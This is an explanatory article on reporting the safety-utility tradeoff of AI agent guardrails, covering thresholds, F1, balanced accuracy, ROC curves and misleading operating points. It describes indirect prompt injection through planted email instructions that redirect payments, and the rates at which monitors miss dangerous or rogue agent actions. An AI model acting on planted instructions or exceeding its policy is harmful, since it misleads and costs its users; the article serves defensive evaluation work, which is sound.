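# Reporting the safety-utility tradeoff of agent guardrails without cherry-picked operating points

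## What does an agent guardrail decide, and what is an operating point?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things such as read email, query a database, run a command or move money, and picks each next step based on the result. A step can do harm if the model misreads the request, goes further than the user wanted, or follows instructions that a third party has planted in an email or web page (an attack called indirect prompt injection). A guardrail is a component outside the agent's own reasoning that checks the agent's inputs or outputs and allows each one, blocks it or escalates it to a person.

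Guardrails let some dangerous items through and stop some harmless ones. Most have a setting that makes one of these mistakes less common and the other more common, so a figure for either means little unless the reader knows the setting.

### Where a guardrail can act

Suppose a user asks an assistant to read a supplier's latest email, look up the supplier's account and pay the invoice. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works through a similar email-and-payments assistant. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test environment with similar tasks, in which a user wants a bill paid and an attacker wants the money sent elsewhere.

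The first place to put a guardrail is between the tools and the agent, where it screens the supplier's email before the agent reads it. If the email contains a planted line asking for payment to a different account, the guardrail should drop it. But a guardrail can also wrongly flag routine text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, describes a banking task in which the password tool returned the message "Password updated." The detector PIGuard gave this message a score of 1.00, the highest possible, so a deployment that drops flagged outputs would have failed the task even though there was no attack.

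A guardrail can instead check the proposed action, here the transfer call with its recipient and amount, before the money moves. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) places its guardrails at this point and gives them the agent's current plan as well as the call. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* recommends putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, because checks on the user's request and the final answer do not run at every step of a multi-agent workflow.

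Some violations only show up across several steps. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Policy-Compliant Agents*, give the example of a shopping agent whose purchases are each acceptable but together exceed a $200 budget. A guardrail that judges the whole trajectory, meaning the full record of actions and results, can catch this. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) takes this approach and runs its check just before the agent replies to the user, partly because checking after every call would cause a long delay in a task with hundreds of calls. The drawback is that actions such as payments have already gone through by then. Wen and colleagues also test whether guardrails can predict a violation from the first one to five steps of a trajectory.

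Real products combine these. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers around the company's coding agent: a probe that scans tool outputs and attaches a warning to suspicious ones, and a classifier that evaluates proposed actions. Each layer has its own error rates.

A guardrail's verdict can be more than a yes or no. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) uses three verdicts (execute, ask the user, refuse), and *GuardianAgentBench* lets a guardrail return corrective feedback. The simplest way to count verdicts is to treat anything other than "allow" as a flag, though this is a little unfair to a guardrail that asks a sensible question. Ray notes that escalation is equivalent to blocking only under particular choices of safety and cost measures. Under other choices, the model has to include the human.

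### What sets the strictness

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to act against its safety training. It sorts the mechanisms into rules, trained classifiers and language models acting as judges. Strictness takes a different form in each.

A classifier outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the guardrail intervenes when the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more dangerous cases and more harmless ones. Liu ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors on tool outputs from AgentDojo. At its default threshold of 0.5, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs. When Liu set the threshold so that only 1% of harmless outputs were flagged, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injected ones. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, a Horizon-Labs detector whose training data resembled agent inputs caught 82.2%. Changing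 the threshold trades missed attacks for false alarms, but the detector determines which combinations of the two are possible. The ROC curve shows these combinations by plotting catch rate against false-alarm rate over all thresholds.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that states a safety policy and asks for a verdict such as BLOCK or ALLOW. If the judge gives no score, there is no threshold to adjust, and *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) treats the prompt itself as the remaining control. Changing the prompt can change many verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four models judged the same items under a strict rubric and then a lenient one, and between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts flipped, depending on the model, nearly all from unsafe to safe. A paper that names its judge model but omits the prompt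 therefore leaves out a setting that strongly affects the verdicts. Liu also obtained a score from a judge by comparing the probability of "Yes" with that of "No" as the first word of the answer, which gives the judge an adjustable threshold in addition to its prompt.

A rule-based guardrail is stricter when it has more rules or tighter ones. Ray's assistant has a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient, and a lower cap stops more legitimate payments. Code can check such a rule without error. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks every tool call against a policy written in the formal language Lean. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, unguarded agents built on five different models executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and guarded agents executed none.

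That zero is relative to the policy. A fraudulent payment under the cap breaks no rule, so a rule set can have perfect compliance and still miss real harm. The same caution applies to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026). To count violations by unguarded agents, it runs its own rules in a mode that records but does not block. When the same rules block actions and count violations, the guarded agent scores well almost by construction. Some policies also cannot be checked exactly. Ray's example is a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. A guardrail can check recipients against a list, but it needs a fallible judge to decide whether a message contains personal information.

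The last common design is a fast filter followed by a slower check. In Anthropic's system, the first stage answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking." Whatever it flags goes to a second stage, which uses the same prompt with a different final instruction that asks for careful reasoning. An action is blocked only if both stages object, so the second stage can remove false alarms but can never recover a danger that the first stage let through. The measured effect was large:

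| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic data thefts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter plus slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

These are two settings of one guardrail, and which is better depends on how harmful a miss is compared with an interruption. The 17% is a rough figure because it represents about nine misses among only 52 real dangerous actions. Other cascades have a more explicit adjustable setting. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a prompt-screening pipeline in which a small classifier passes a prompt to a larger model whenever the classifier's confidence is within 0.15 of the decision boundary. Narrowing that band saves computation but raises the share of dangerous prompts missed.

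Each of these settings gives the guardrail an operating point, which is the pair of error rates, or of safety and completion figures, that it has at that setting. A guardrail that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" and has no adjustable setting also has an operating point, because its developers fixed its strictness when they chose the training data, the prompt or the rules. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier from Meta, using its native safe/unsafe output. It flagged 85% of the violations in a hand-built set while blocking 9% of compliant actions. On AgentDojo injections, it flagged 54% while blocking 10%. The operating point therefore depends on the kind of data as well as the guardrail, and it can shift substantially when the data change and the setting does not.

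### Hits, misses and false alarms

Each item a guardrail checks is either dangerous or harmless, and the guardrail either flags it or lets it pass. That leaves four outcomes. A hit is a dangerous item flagged, a miss is a dangerous item let through, a false alarm is a harmless item flagged, and a correct pass is a harmless item let through. The standard rates are all ratios of these counts:

- Catch rate (also true-positive rate or recall) = hits ÷ all dangerous items. The miss rate is 1 minus this.
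- False-alarm rate (false-positive rate) = false alarms ÷ all harmless items.
- Precision = hits ÷ all flagged items.
- F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate), an average that is low if either part is low.
- Base rate = dangerous items ÷ all items.

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching agents that go rogue, compares an LLM judge with a set of static pattern rules. Its test set has a base rate of 8.1%. Scaled to 1,000 items and rounded, the published rates give these counts:

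| | LLM judge | Static rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 77 | 70 |
| Misses | 4 | 11 |
| False alarms | 51 | 717 |
| Correct passes | 868 | 202 |
| Catch rate | 95.4% | 86% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.6% | 78% |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| F1 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

The static rules have a respectable catch rate, but they flag more than three quarters of the harmless items, and about 91% of their alerts are false.

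Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the guardrail. Suppose the judge keeps both its error rates but only 1% of items are dangerous. Out of 1,000 items, it now produces roughly 10 hits and 55 false alarms, and its precision falls from 0.60 to about 0.15. F1 also changes with the base rate because it includes precision. A change in the mix of dangerous and harmless items does not affect the catch rate or the false-alarm rate, because each is computed within one class.

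Guardrails that barely discriminate can also get misleadingly good scores on F1 or plain accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are right). In the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, 42.4% of examples are policy violations, so a guardrail that flagged every example would have an accuracy of 0.424 and an F1 of about 0.596. The original Llama Guard scored almost exactly the same, with 0.4256 and 0.5957. Llama Guard 2 had an accuracy of 0.5753 and an F1 of 0.0016, about what a guardrail that flags nothing would get. Llama Guard had a far higher F1 and Llama Guard 2 had a higher accuracy, but neither was telling violations from compliant behaviour. Both are content-safety filters working outside their intended job, so these results don't measure how well they do that job.

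### Measures for the whole agent

Error rates measure how often the guardrail's verdicts are wrong. Agent papers more often report task outcomes, which also depend on the agent and what it does after being blocked.

Debenedetti and colleagues defined three measures that many later papers adopted. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is met. Definitions vary between papers. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, define utility under attack as the share of tasks solved when injected content is present. This definition doesn't mention side effects, so a run that paid both the supplier and the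 thief would count as a success.

An attack succeeds only if the guardrail misses it and the agent acts on it, so the attack success rate can be lower than the guardrail's miss rate. *SoK* reports both, calling the share of attacks that get past the guardrail the "pass guardrail rate". The difference matters most with strong models. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no guardrail. Adding PIGuard lowered that rate to 0.0%, but most of the safety came from the model. PIGuard also cut task completion without attack from 89.5% to 54.4%.

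When the concern is rule-breaking rather than attacks, papers report a compliance rate, the share of runs or actions that break no stated rule. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) combines compliance with completion in a measure called Completion under Policy, which credits a task only if the agent finishes it without breaking a rule. *HarmonyGuard* (2025) expresses the same idea as the average of C × P across tasks, where C is 1 if the agent completed the task and P is 1 if it complied. Levy and colleagues found that three web agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average but only 15.0% under policy, so more than a third of the completed tasks involved a violation.

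A useful check on any of these measures is the score it would give to a guardrail that blocks everything.

| Measure | Guardrail that blocks everything | Guardrail that blocks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 100%, the best possible | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 100%, the worst possible | 0%, the best possible |
| Attack success rate | 0%, the best possible | The bare agent's rate |
| Compliance rate | 100%, the best possible | The bare agent's rate |
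| Completion without attack | Near 0% | The bare agent's rate |
| Completion under attack | Near 0% | The bare agent's rate |
| Completion without any violation | Near 0% | The bare agent's rate |

Blocking every action brings task completion close to zero, though an occasional task needs no tools and can still be completed. It also gives a perfect score on all three pure safety measures, which are catch rate, attack success rate and compliance rate. The compliance score is perfect only if the rules forbid things, because an agent that does nothing can still break a rule that requires it to act, such as one telling it to report an error. In Ray's theory, a method that guarantees a low miss rate can likewise meet its guarantee by blocking every action, an outcome Ray calls vacuous.

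Completion under Policy is harder to game, and Levy and colleagues recommend it because it penalises excessive caution as well as recklessness. An agent gets zero for the task whether a guardrail stopped it before a harmless payment or it emptied the account.

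## What do one safety number and one completion number hide?

One safety figure and one completion figure describe a guardrail at a single setting. If two guardrails are compared and one runs at a stricter setting, part of the gap between their figures comes from the choice of settings, and readers can't tell how much from the figures alone.

In an invented example, guardrails A and B each score an agent's proposed actions and have an adjustable threshold. The table gives the share of dangerous actions each one catches at five false-alarm rates.

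| False-alarm rate | Catch rate of A | Catch rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50% | 20% |
| 1% | 60% | 30% |
| 5% | 75% | 70% |
| 10% | 80% | 90% |
| 20% | 85% | 97% |

Suppose B's developers run B at a 10% false-alarm rate and A at 1%, and report that B catches 90% of dangerous actions while A catches 60%. Both numbers are correct, but B stops ten times as many harmless actions. When both run at a 1% false-alarm rate, A catches 60% and B catches 30%. When both run at 10%, A catches 80% and B catches 90%. The better choice therefore depends on how many false alarms the user can tolerate.

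False alarms stop legitimate work, so the agent guarded by B would probably finish fewer tasks than the agent guarded by A. Adding a completion figure would show readers that B offers more safety and less completion, but not whether A would match B's safety if allowed as many false alarms. In this example it would not, because A catches only 80% at that false-alarm rate, but the published figures would be the same if A caught 95% there.

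### How F1 changes with the test mix

Many papers give each guardrail a single F1 score, which is 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms). On a test set of 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 harmless actions, guardrail B at its 10% setting has 900 hits, 100 misses and 100 false alarms, so its F1 is 1,800 ÷ 2,000 = 0.90. Guardrail A at its 1% setting has 600 hits, 400 misses and 10 false alarms, so its F1 is 1,200 ÷ 1,610, or about 0.75.

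Now suppose only one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, B produces 90 hits, 10 misses and 9,990 false alarms, and its F1 falls to about 0.02. A produces 60 hits, 40 misses and 999 false alarms, for an F1 of about 0.10.

| Share of actions that are dangerous | F1 of A at 1% false alarms | F1 of B at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 0.15 |
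| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The guardrails and their thresholds are the same in every row. A ranks higher when the base rate of dangerous items is below about 14.5%, and B ranks higher above that.

### Five ways a result can mislead

The simplest way to cherry-pick is to choose a favourable threshold for one's own method, as in the comparison of B at 10% with A at 1%. Holding every method to the same false-alarm rate removes that advantage, but someone still has to choose the rate. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) tested Iris, their company's classifier for chat conversations, against seven other models. On user requests, its F1 was 88.8%, almost level with the 88.5% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge. With both models limited to flagging 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. With a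 10% limit, they caught 88.6% and 87.3%.

The jump occurs because DeepSeek's scores cluster near 0 and 1. Its ordinary verdicts flagged 8.6% of safe requests, which is within the 10% limit but above the 5% one. Getting below 5% took a much stricter threshold, which also discarded many correct flags. A 5% limit is reasonable for a team with few reviewers, and Ovalle and colleagues publish both results. But a reader who saw only the 5% comparison would get a very different impression from one who saw only the 10% comparison.

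Untuned baselines have a similar effect. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) describes researchers who tune their own algorithm well and its competitors poorly. In the invented example with equal classes, B's best F1 is 0.90, and A scores 0.75 if B's developers leave it at its 1% setting. Tuning A as well would move it to its 10% setting, raising its F1 to 0.84 and cutting B's lead from 0.15 to 0.06.

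Tuning includes settings other than the threshold, such as reasoning effort. The Iris comparison ran the reasoning models at their highest effort setting, but at the 5% limit Qwen3.8-27B caught more harmful requests at low effort (70.6%) than at its highest (66.1%). Using the low-effort result cuts Iris's lead over Qwen from 12.5 points to 8.

Weak baselines can be very common in a field. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of them understated the performance of the standard methods. Those papers come from a distant field, so we can't use that count to estimate how common weak baselines are in guardrail papers.

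A third problem is that a report may leave out one axis of the tradeoff. The static rules in *StepShield* would look competitive if we knew only their catch rate. Later researchers may also have to assume a value for the missing figure. *Gate AI* (2026) compares its detector with competitors at each competitor's published false-alarm rate. The security company Lakera had published no false-alarm rate for three sets of attacks, so the comparison assumes 1%. Making the same assumption about B's 90% catch rate would credit B with three times what it catches at a 1% false-alarm rate.

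Even a published rate can be wrong. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examined the public code for a set of text-similarity guardrails for agents. When the code had no data point at exactly the requested threshold, it estimated the error rates by drawing a straight line between neighbouring thresholds. For one guardrail at a threshold of 0.5, this gave a false-alarm rate of 50%, while direct counting gave 1.5% (23 of 1,500 harmless items). Counting changed the false-alarm rate in 19 of 21 configurations.

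Composite scores hide which kind of error a guardrail makes. They can also disagree with each other. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compared two LLM judges on 1,000 items, of which 8.3% were violations:

| | More sensitive judge | More cautious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 76% | 57% |
| False-alarm rate | 15% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
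| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The cautious judge scores higher on accuracy and F1, but the sensitive one scores higher on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the catch rate and the share of harmless items correctly passed. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy because it does not depend on the base rate. This makes sense for their purpose, which is to compare estimates of how often different models break a rule.

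Balanced accuracy works less well for a guardrail that blocks actions, because it gives a percentage point of catch rate the same weight as a percentage point of false-alarm rate. B scores 0.90 at 10% false alarms and A scores about 0.80 at 1%, however rare dangerous actions are. But when one action in 1,000 is dangerous, B catches 30 more dangerous actions than A per 100,000 actions and raises 8,991 more false alarms. Some users would accept that tradeoff, but many would not.

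The last problem is that the test set may not have a realistic mix of safe and dangerous actions. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) warns that precision and F1 look too good when a test set has a larger share of positive items than real use does. If half the actions are dangerous, 90% of B's alerts are correct, but that falls below 1% if only one action in 1,000 is dangerous. The paper suggests recalculating precision for the real base rate or plotting it over a range of base rates. Anyone who has the catch rate and false-alarm rate can do this.

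An easy test set can also make a mediocre guardrail look as good as a strong one. Many of the models that Ovalle and colleagues tested scored above 95% F1 on several public benchmarks but differed widely on the company's own test set, which includes borderline cases.

### Deliberate selection and copied defaults

Any of these problems can arise because a researcher tries several thresholds, limits and metrics and deliberately publishes the combination that gives the new method its largest lead, or because a researcher uses each guardrail's default verdict out of habit, as earlier papers did. The table may look the same either way, so a suspicious operating point is poor evidence of bad intent.

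Habit probably explains much of why papers report a single operating point. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compares 19 guardrails using their plain safe-or-unsafe outputs, and one reason it gives is that this "aligns with the literature". It reports false-alarm rates next to catch rates, so readers can at least see how far apart the guardrails' operating points are. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* describes how weak baselines spread when researchers reuse an earlier experimental design without questioning it.

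*Chasing Shadows* (2025) looked for nine methodological pitfalls in 72 security and software-engineering papers that involve language models. Those papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained. The authors take this as a sign that most pitfalls go unrecognised, which is plausible, but some researchers may have known about a weakness and not reported it.

A copied default threshold can bias a comparison even if nobody chose it to favor one method. It may suit a different job, as PIGuard's many false alarms on tool outputs suggest. Researchers may also tune the threshold carefully for the new method and use defaults for everything else, which can benefit the new method even if nobody intends to deceive.

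### What happens when researchers move the threshold

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested the usual threshold of 0.5. Their benchmark has 21,640 samples in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, all of them chat prompts and responses, not agent actions. They scored each sample using the probabilities a model gave to the words "safe" and "unsafe", and then varied the threshold for three models. For the two safety classifiers, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. Changing the threshold made little difference for Gemma-3 27B, a general-purpose model. A comparison at 0.5 therefore understates the two classifiers' performance relative to Gemma's.

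Their results at a fixed threshold also show how F1 can reward over-flagging. On a set of 600 general prompts, averaged over the eight languages, the results were:

| | Gemma-3 27B | LlamaGuard-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 81.9 | 78.6 |
| False-alarm rate | 55.1% | 12.2% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds | 87.7 | 90.8 |

Gemma has the highest F1 but flags more than half of the harmless prompts. About 58% of the prompts in this set are harmful, so a guardrail that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of about 74.

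Tasawong and colleagues' result does not establish 0.1 as the right default, because they found the peak on the test data itself, which tends to make the chosen threshold look better than it is. The best threshold for F1 also depends on how common dangerous actions are. For guardrail A, the best of the five settings is the one with 10% false alarms when half of all actions are dangerous, but the one with 0.5% false alarms when one action in 1,000 is.

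*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) provides a more direct test of how much a published lead depends on thresholds. Its guardrail, TACIT, passes the record of an agent's run through a language model and applies a small classifier, called a probe, to the model's internal activations. The paper compares TACIT with three released guard models on six agent-safety benchmarks, using 1,900 held-out trajectories. It scores them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for dangerous trajectories and the F1 for harmless ones.

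They scored the guard models twice, first with the decision rule each model was released with, then with a new threshold for each model on each benchmark. They chose each new threshold using training and validation data and applied it once to the test data. The simplest version of TACIT scored 80.7 with a threshold of 0.5 throughout.

| Guard model | Score with released rule | Score after recalibration | TACIT's lead before | TACIT's lead after |
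|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 38.4 | 54.4 | 42.3 | 26.3 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 52.2 | 60.9 | 28.5 | 19.8 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 62.3 | 65.5 | 18.4 | 15.2 |

Most of the lead remains, including about five sixths of it against AgentDoG, the strongest competitor. The threshold accounted for 16 points of the 42-point lead over Qwen3Guard.

Recalibration had a larger effect on the ranking of the guard models themselves. On TraceSafe, a benchmark of tool-calling trajectories, Qwen3Guard rose from 34.7 to 64.9 and moved from last to first among the three. Under its released rule, it had caught less than 1% of the dangerous trajectories. A guardrail that flagged nothing would score about 34, so the original result mostly reflected an unsuitable threshold. But on trajectories from AgentDojo, Qwen3Guard scored 44.9 both before and after recalibration, which is also about what a guardrail that flags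 nothing would score. A new threshold can only use information already in the scores, so it can't help if they barely separate dangerous runs from harmless ones.

Part of the lead that remains after recalibration comes from TACIT having trained on other trajectories from the same six benchmarks. In a harder test, Jiao and Anderson trained TACIT on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth. The simple version averaged 62.6 against 61.1 for AgentDoG, and the best version averaged 65.7. The guard models kept their released rules in this test, and recalibration had given AgentDoG 3.2 points in the earlier comparison, more than the simple version's lead of 1.5. That lead is therefore too small to separate from the choice of threshold. This doesn't prove that a recalibrated AgentDoG would have won, since recalibrating it on the sixth benchmark would give it data that TACIT didn't have.

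### Similar accuracy from very different guardrails

Moving thresholds requires access to scores, but the published figures are sometimes enough to show that two guardrails with the same headline result behave differently. *HazardAuditor* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares its own guard model with more than 20 others and reports precision and catch rate as well as accuracy. These are four of its results on ATBench, a benchmark of long agent trajectories. About half of the trajectories are dangerous, so the false-alarm rates can be calculated from precision and catch rate.

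| Model | Accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen2.5-7B | 87.4% | 95.6% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.2% | 80.8% | 6% |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 50.9% | 2.8% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.6% | 99.2% | 100% |

AgentDoG and Gemini are almost tied on accuracy, but Gemini misses more than four times as many dangerous trajectories and AgentDoG raises more than three times as many false alarms. A bank and the developer of a coding assistant could reasonably choose different ones. ShieldGemma and Llama are also nearly tied, although one flags almost nothing and the other almost everything.

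HazardAuditor's own figures are harder to interpret. On ATBench, Feng and colleagues report an accuracy of 88.4%, a precision of 89.5%, a catch rate of 88.4% and an F1 of 88.3%. The F1 for a single class always lies between its precision and its catch rate, but 88.3% is below both, so these can't all be figures for the dangerous class. They look like averages over the dangerous and harmless classes, unlike the figures for the other models.

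If so, they fit two different guardrails. One catches about 97% of dangerous trajectories with a false-alarm rate of about 20%, and the other catches about 80% with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Feng and colleagues write that HazardAuditor's precision and catch rate for dangerous trajectories never differ by more than 1.1 points. But on this reading, precision and catch rate would differ by roughly 15 points on ATBench, and the published figures do not show which is higher.

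## How does an ROC curve compare guardrails?

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots every operating point that a guardrail can reach by moving its threshold. Plotting two guardrails together lets readers compare them at the same false-alarm rate, whatever settings their developers prefer.

### Drawing the curve

To draw the curve, we need test items that we know are dangerous or harmless. We run the guardrail on each item and sort the items by score, highest first. The threshold starts above the top score, so the guardrail flags nothing. We then lower it past one item at a time and plot the catch rate against the false-alarm rate after each step. Passing a dangerous item moves the curve up, and passing a harmless one moves it right.

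Here is an invented set of four dangerous and five harmless actions:

| Score of the item just passed | Type | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Dangerous | 25% | 0% |
| 0.91 | Dangerous | 50% | 0% |
| 0.84 | Harmless | 50% | 20% |
| 0.76 | Dangerous | 75% | 20% |
| 0.60 | Harmless | 75% | 40% |
| 0.45 | Dangerous | 100% | 40% |
| 0.30 | Harmless | 100% | 60% |
| 0.20 | Harmless | 100% | 80% |
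| 0.08 | Harmless | 100% | 100% |

An ROC curve depends only on the order of a guardrail's scores. Halving every score would leave the curve unchanged, so we can compare guardrails that score on different scales.

No threshold can separate items with the same score, so Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, count all the tied items before plotting the next point. Otherwise the curve would look better or worse depending on the order in which the tied items were listed. Ties are common with LLM judges, whose scores often bunch near 0 and 1, so a judge's curve may have few actual operating points at low false-alarm rates. A guardrail that only outputs "safe" or "unsafe" gives a single point.

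A guardrail that never flags anything is at the bottom left corner of the plot, one that flags everything is at the top right, and a perfect one is at the top left. The diagonal from bottom left to top right represents guessing. A guardrail that flags 30% of items at random flags 30% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the harmless ones.

Real detectors can fall below the diagonal. Liu ran ProtectAI v2, a small prompt-injection classifier, on BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables and code answers. At its default threshold, the classifier flagged 9.0% of the injected texts and 12.6% of the harmless ones.

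### When one curve is above another

If one guardrail's curve is above another's at every false-alarm rate, the first guardrail dominates the second. It is the better choice regardless of the base rate and how harmful each kind of error is, at least on data like the test set.

The invented guardrails A and B from the earlier example do not have this relationship. At a 5% false-alarm rate, A catches 75% of dangerous actions and B catches 70%, but at 10%, A catches 80% and B catches 90%. If we join the points with straight lines, the curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 6.7%, above which B is better.

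ROC curves seem to cross often. Provost and Fawcett examined Andrew Bradley's comparison of six learning methods on six medical data sets and found that no method dominated on any of them. In their own work with Ron Kohavi, one method dominated on only one of ten data sets. Hand (2009) suggests in *Measuring classifier performance* that this happens because developers usually improve a classifier in small steps and compare similar versions. Similar classifiers have similar curves, and one is unlikely to stay above the other along its whole length.

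### The convex hull

A user with access to both guardrails can do better than either curve by choosing between them at random. Suppose we flip a fair coin for each action to choose between A at its 5% setting and B at its 10% setting. Half the harmless actions face a 5% chance of a false alarm and half face a 10% chance, so the overall false-alarm rate is 7.5%. The catch rate is likewise halfway between 75% and 90%, or 82.5%. At that false-alarm rate, A alone would catch about 77.5% and B alone about 80%.

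Choosing between the two settings with a weighted coin gives any other point on the straight line between them, depending on the weight. For example, using B for a random 20% of actions gives a 6% false-alarm rate and a 78% catch rate.

The convex hull is the boundary formed by stretching a string over the top of all the available points, including the two corners for flagging nothing and flagging everything. For A and B, the hull follows A up to 5% false alarms, crosses in a straight line to B at 10%, and follows B from there. Provost and Fawcett prove that random mixing can reach every point on the hull. They also show that some point on the hull is at least as good as every available guardrail, for any measure that never falls when the catch rate rises and never rises when the false-alarm rate rises. The base rate and the relative losses from misses and false alarms determine which point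 has the lowest expected loss, because operating points with equal expected loss lie on a straight line.

The hull can rule out a guardrail that looks competitive. Suppose guardrail C has one fixed setting, with a 7% false-alarm rate and an 80% catch rate. At 7%, A catches about 77% and B about 78%, so C is above both curves. But the hull reaches 81% at that rate, so a mixture of A and B would be slightly better than C.

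Few companies would want a coin flip to decide whether a payment goes through. The calculation also assumes that each attack is tried only once. If A misses an attack that B catches, an attacker who can retry with a new coin flip each time will soon get it through. The hull is therefore more useful for comparing guardrails than for building one. A new guardrail has to beat the hull to add anything to those already available.

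### Why low false-alarm rates matter most

Most of what an agent does is harmless, so false alerts can easily outnumber real ones. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, precision is:

*b* × *c* ÷ (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about 5.7% of A's alerts at its 1% setting are for dangerous actions (0.0006 ÷ (0.0006 + 0.00999)), or one in 18. For B at 10%, it is one in 112. The table shows the same calculation for all five settings.

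| False-alarm rate | A: alerts per real danger caught | B: alerts per real danger caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11 | 26 |
| 1% | 18 | 34 |
| 5% | 68 | 72 |
| 10% | 126 | 112 |
| 20% | 236 | 207 |

Even one real alert in 18 may be too few for a team that has to review every alert. At this base rate, a guardrail that catches 60% of dangerous actions would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.06% for half its alerts to be real. A user for whom misses would be very harmful might still accept many more false alarms.

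Liu cites a precedent for this argument from security research, the 2022 paper *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* by Carlini and colleagues. Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The paper argues for judging them by how many members they identify at very low false-positive rates. An attack that is right slightly more often than chance across all records may not identify any single record with confidence.

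False-alarm rates from 0 to 1% take up only a hundredth of the width of an ordinary ROC plot, so this region is hard to see. In 1997, Martin, Doddington and colleagues proposed the detection error tradeoff (DET) plot for systems that recognise speakers and languages, in *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance*. A DET plot has the miss rate on one axis and the false-alarm rate on the other, so lower is better on both.

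The DET plot also changes the spacing of the axes. It places each rate at the point on a bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre, so 50% is at 0, 10% is at −1.28, 1% is at −2.33 and 0.1% is at −3.09. This makes the step from 1% to 0.1% more than half as long as the step from 50% to 10%. If the scores of dangerous and harmless items each follow a bell curve, the DET curve is a straight line. A simpler option is to keep the catch rate and put the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic axis, as Liu does.

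Martin and colleagues also required participants in their evaluations to submit both yes-or-no decisions and scores. The plots marked the operating point of those decisions and the point on the curve with the lowest weighted error. If the two points are far apart, the developers chose a poor threshold for that weighting. Marking both points would be useful for guardrails because readers could judge the threshold separately from how well the system ranks items.

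### What the area under the curve measures

Many papers reduce the ROC curve to the area under it, written AUC or AUROC. The area is 1 for a perfect guardrail and 0.5 for guessing. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. The nine-item example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one dangerous and one harmless item. The dangerous item scores higher in 17 of them, so the area is 17/20 = 0.85.

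The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on the base rate or the threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing guardrails. But it gives every false-alarm rate equal weight, including rates that no one would accept. If straight lines join each guardrail's points and run out to the corners of the plot, the area is 0.94 for B and 0.89 for A. Yet A catches twice as many dangerous actions as B at a 1% false-alarm rate. About 94% of B's lead in area comes from false-alarm rates above 20%.

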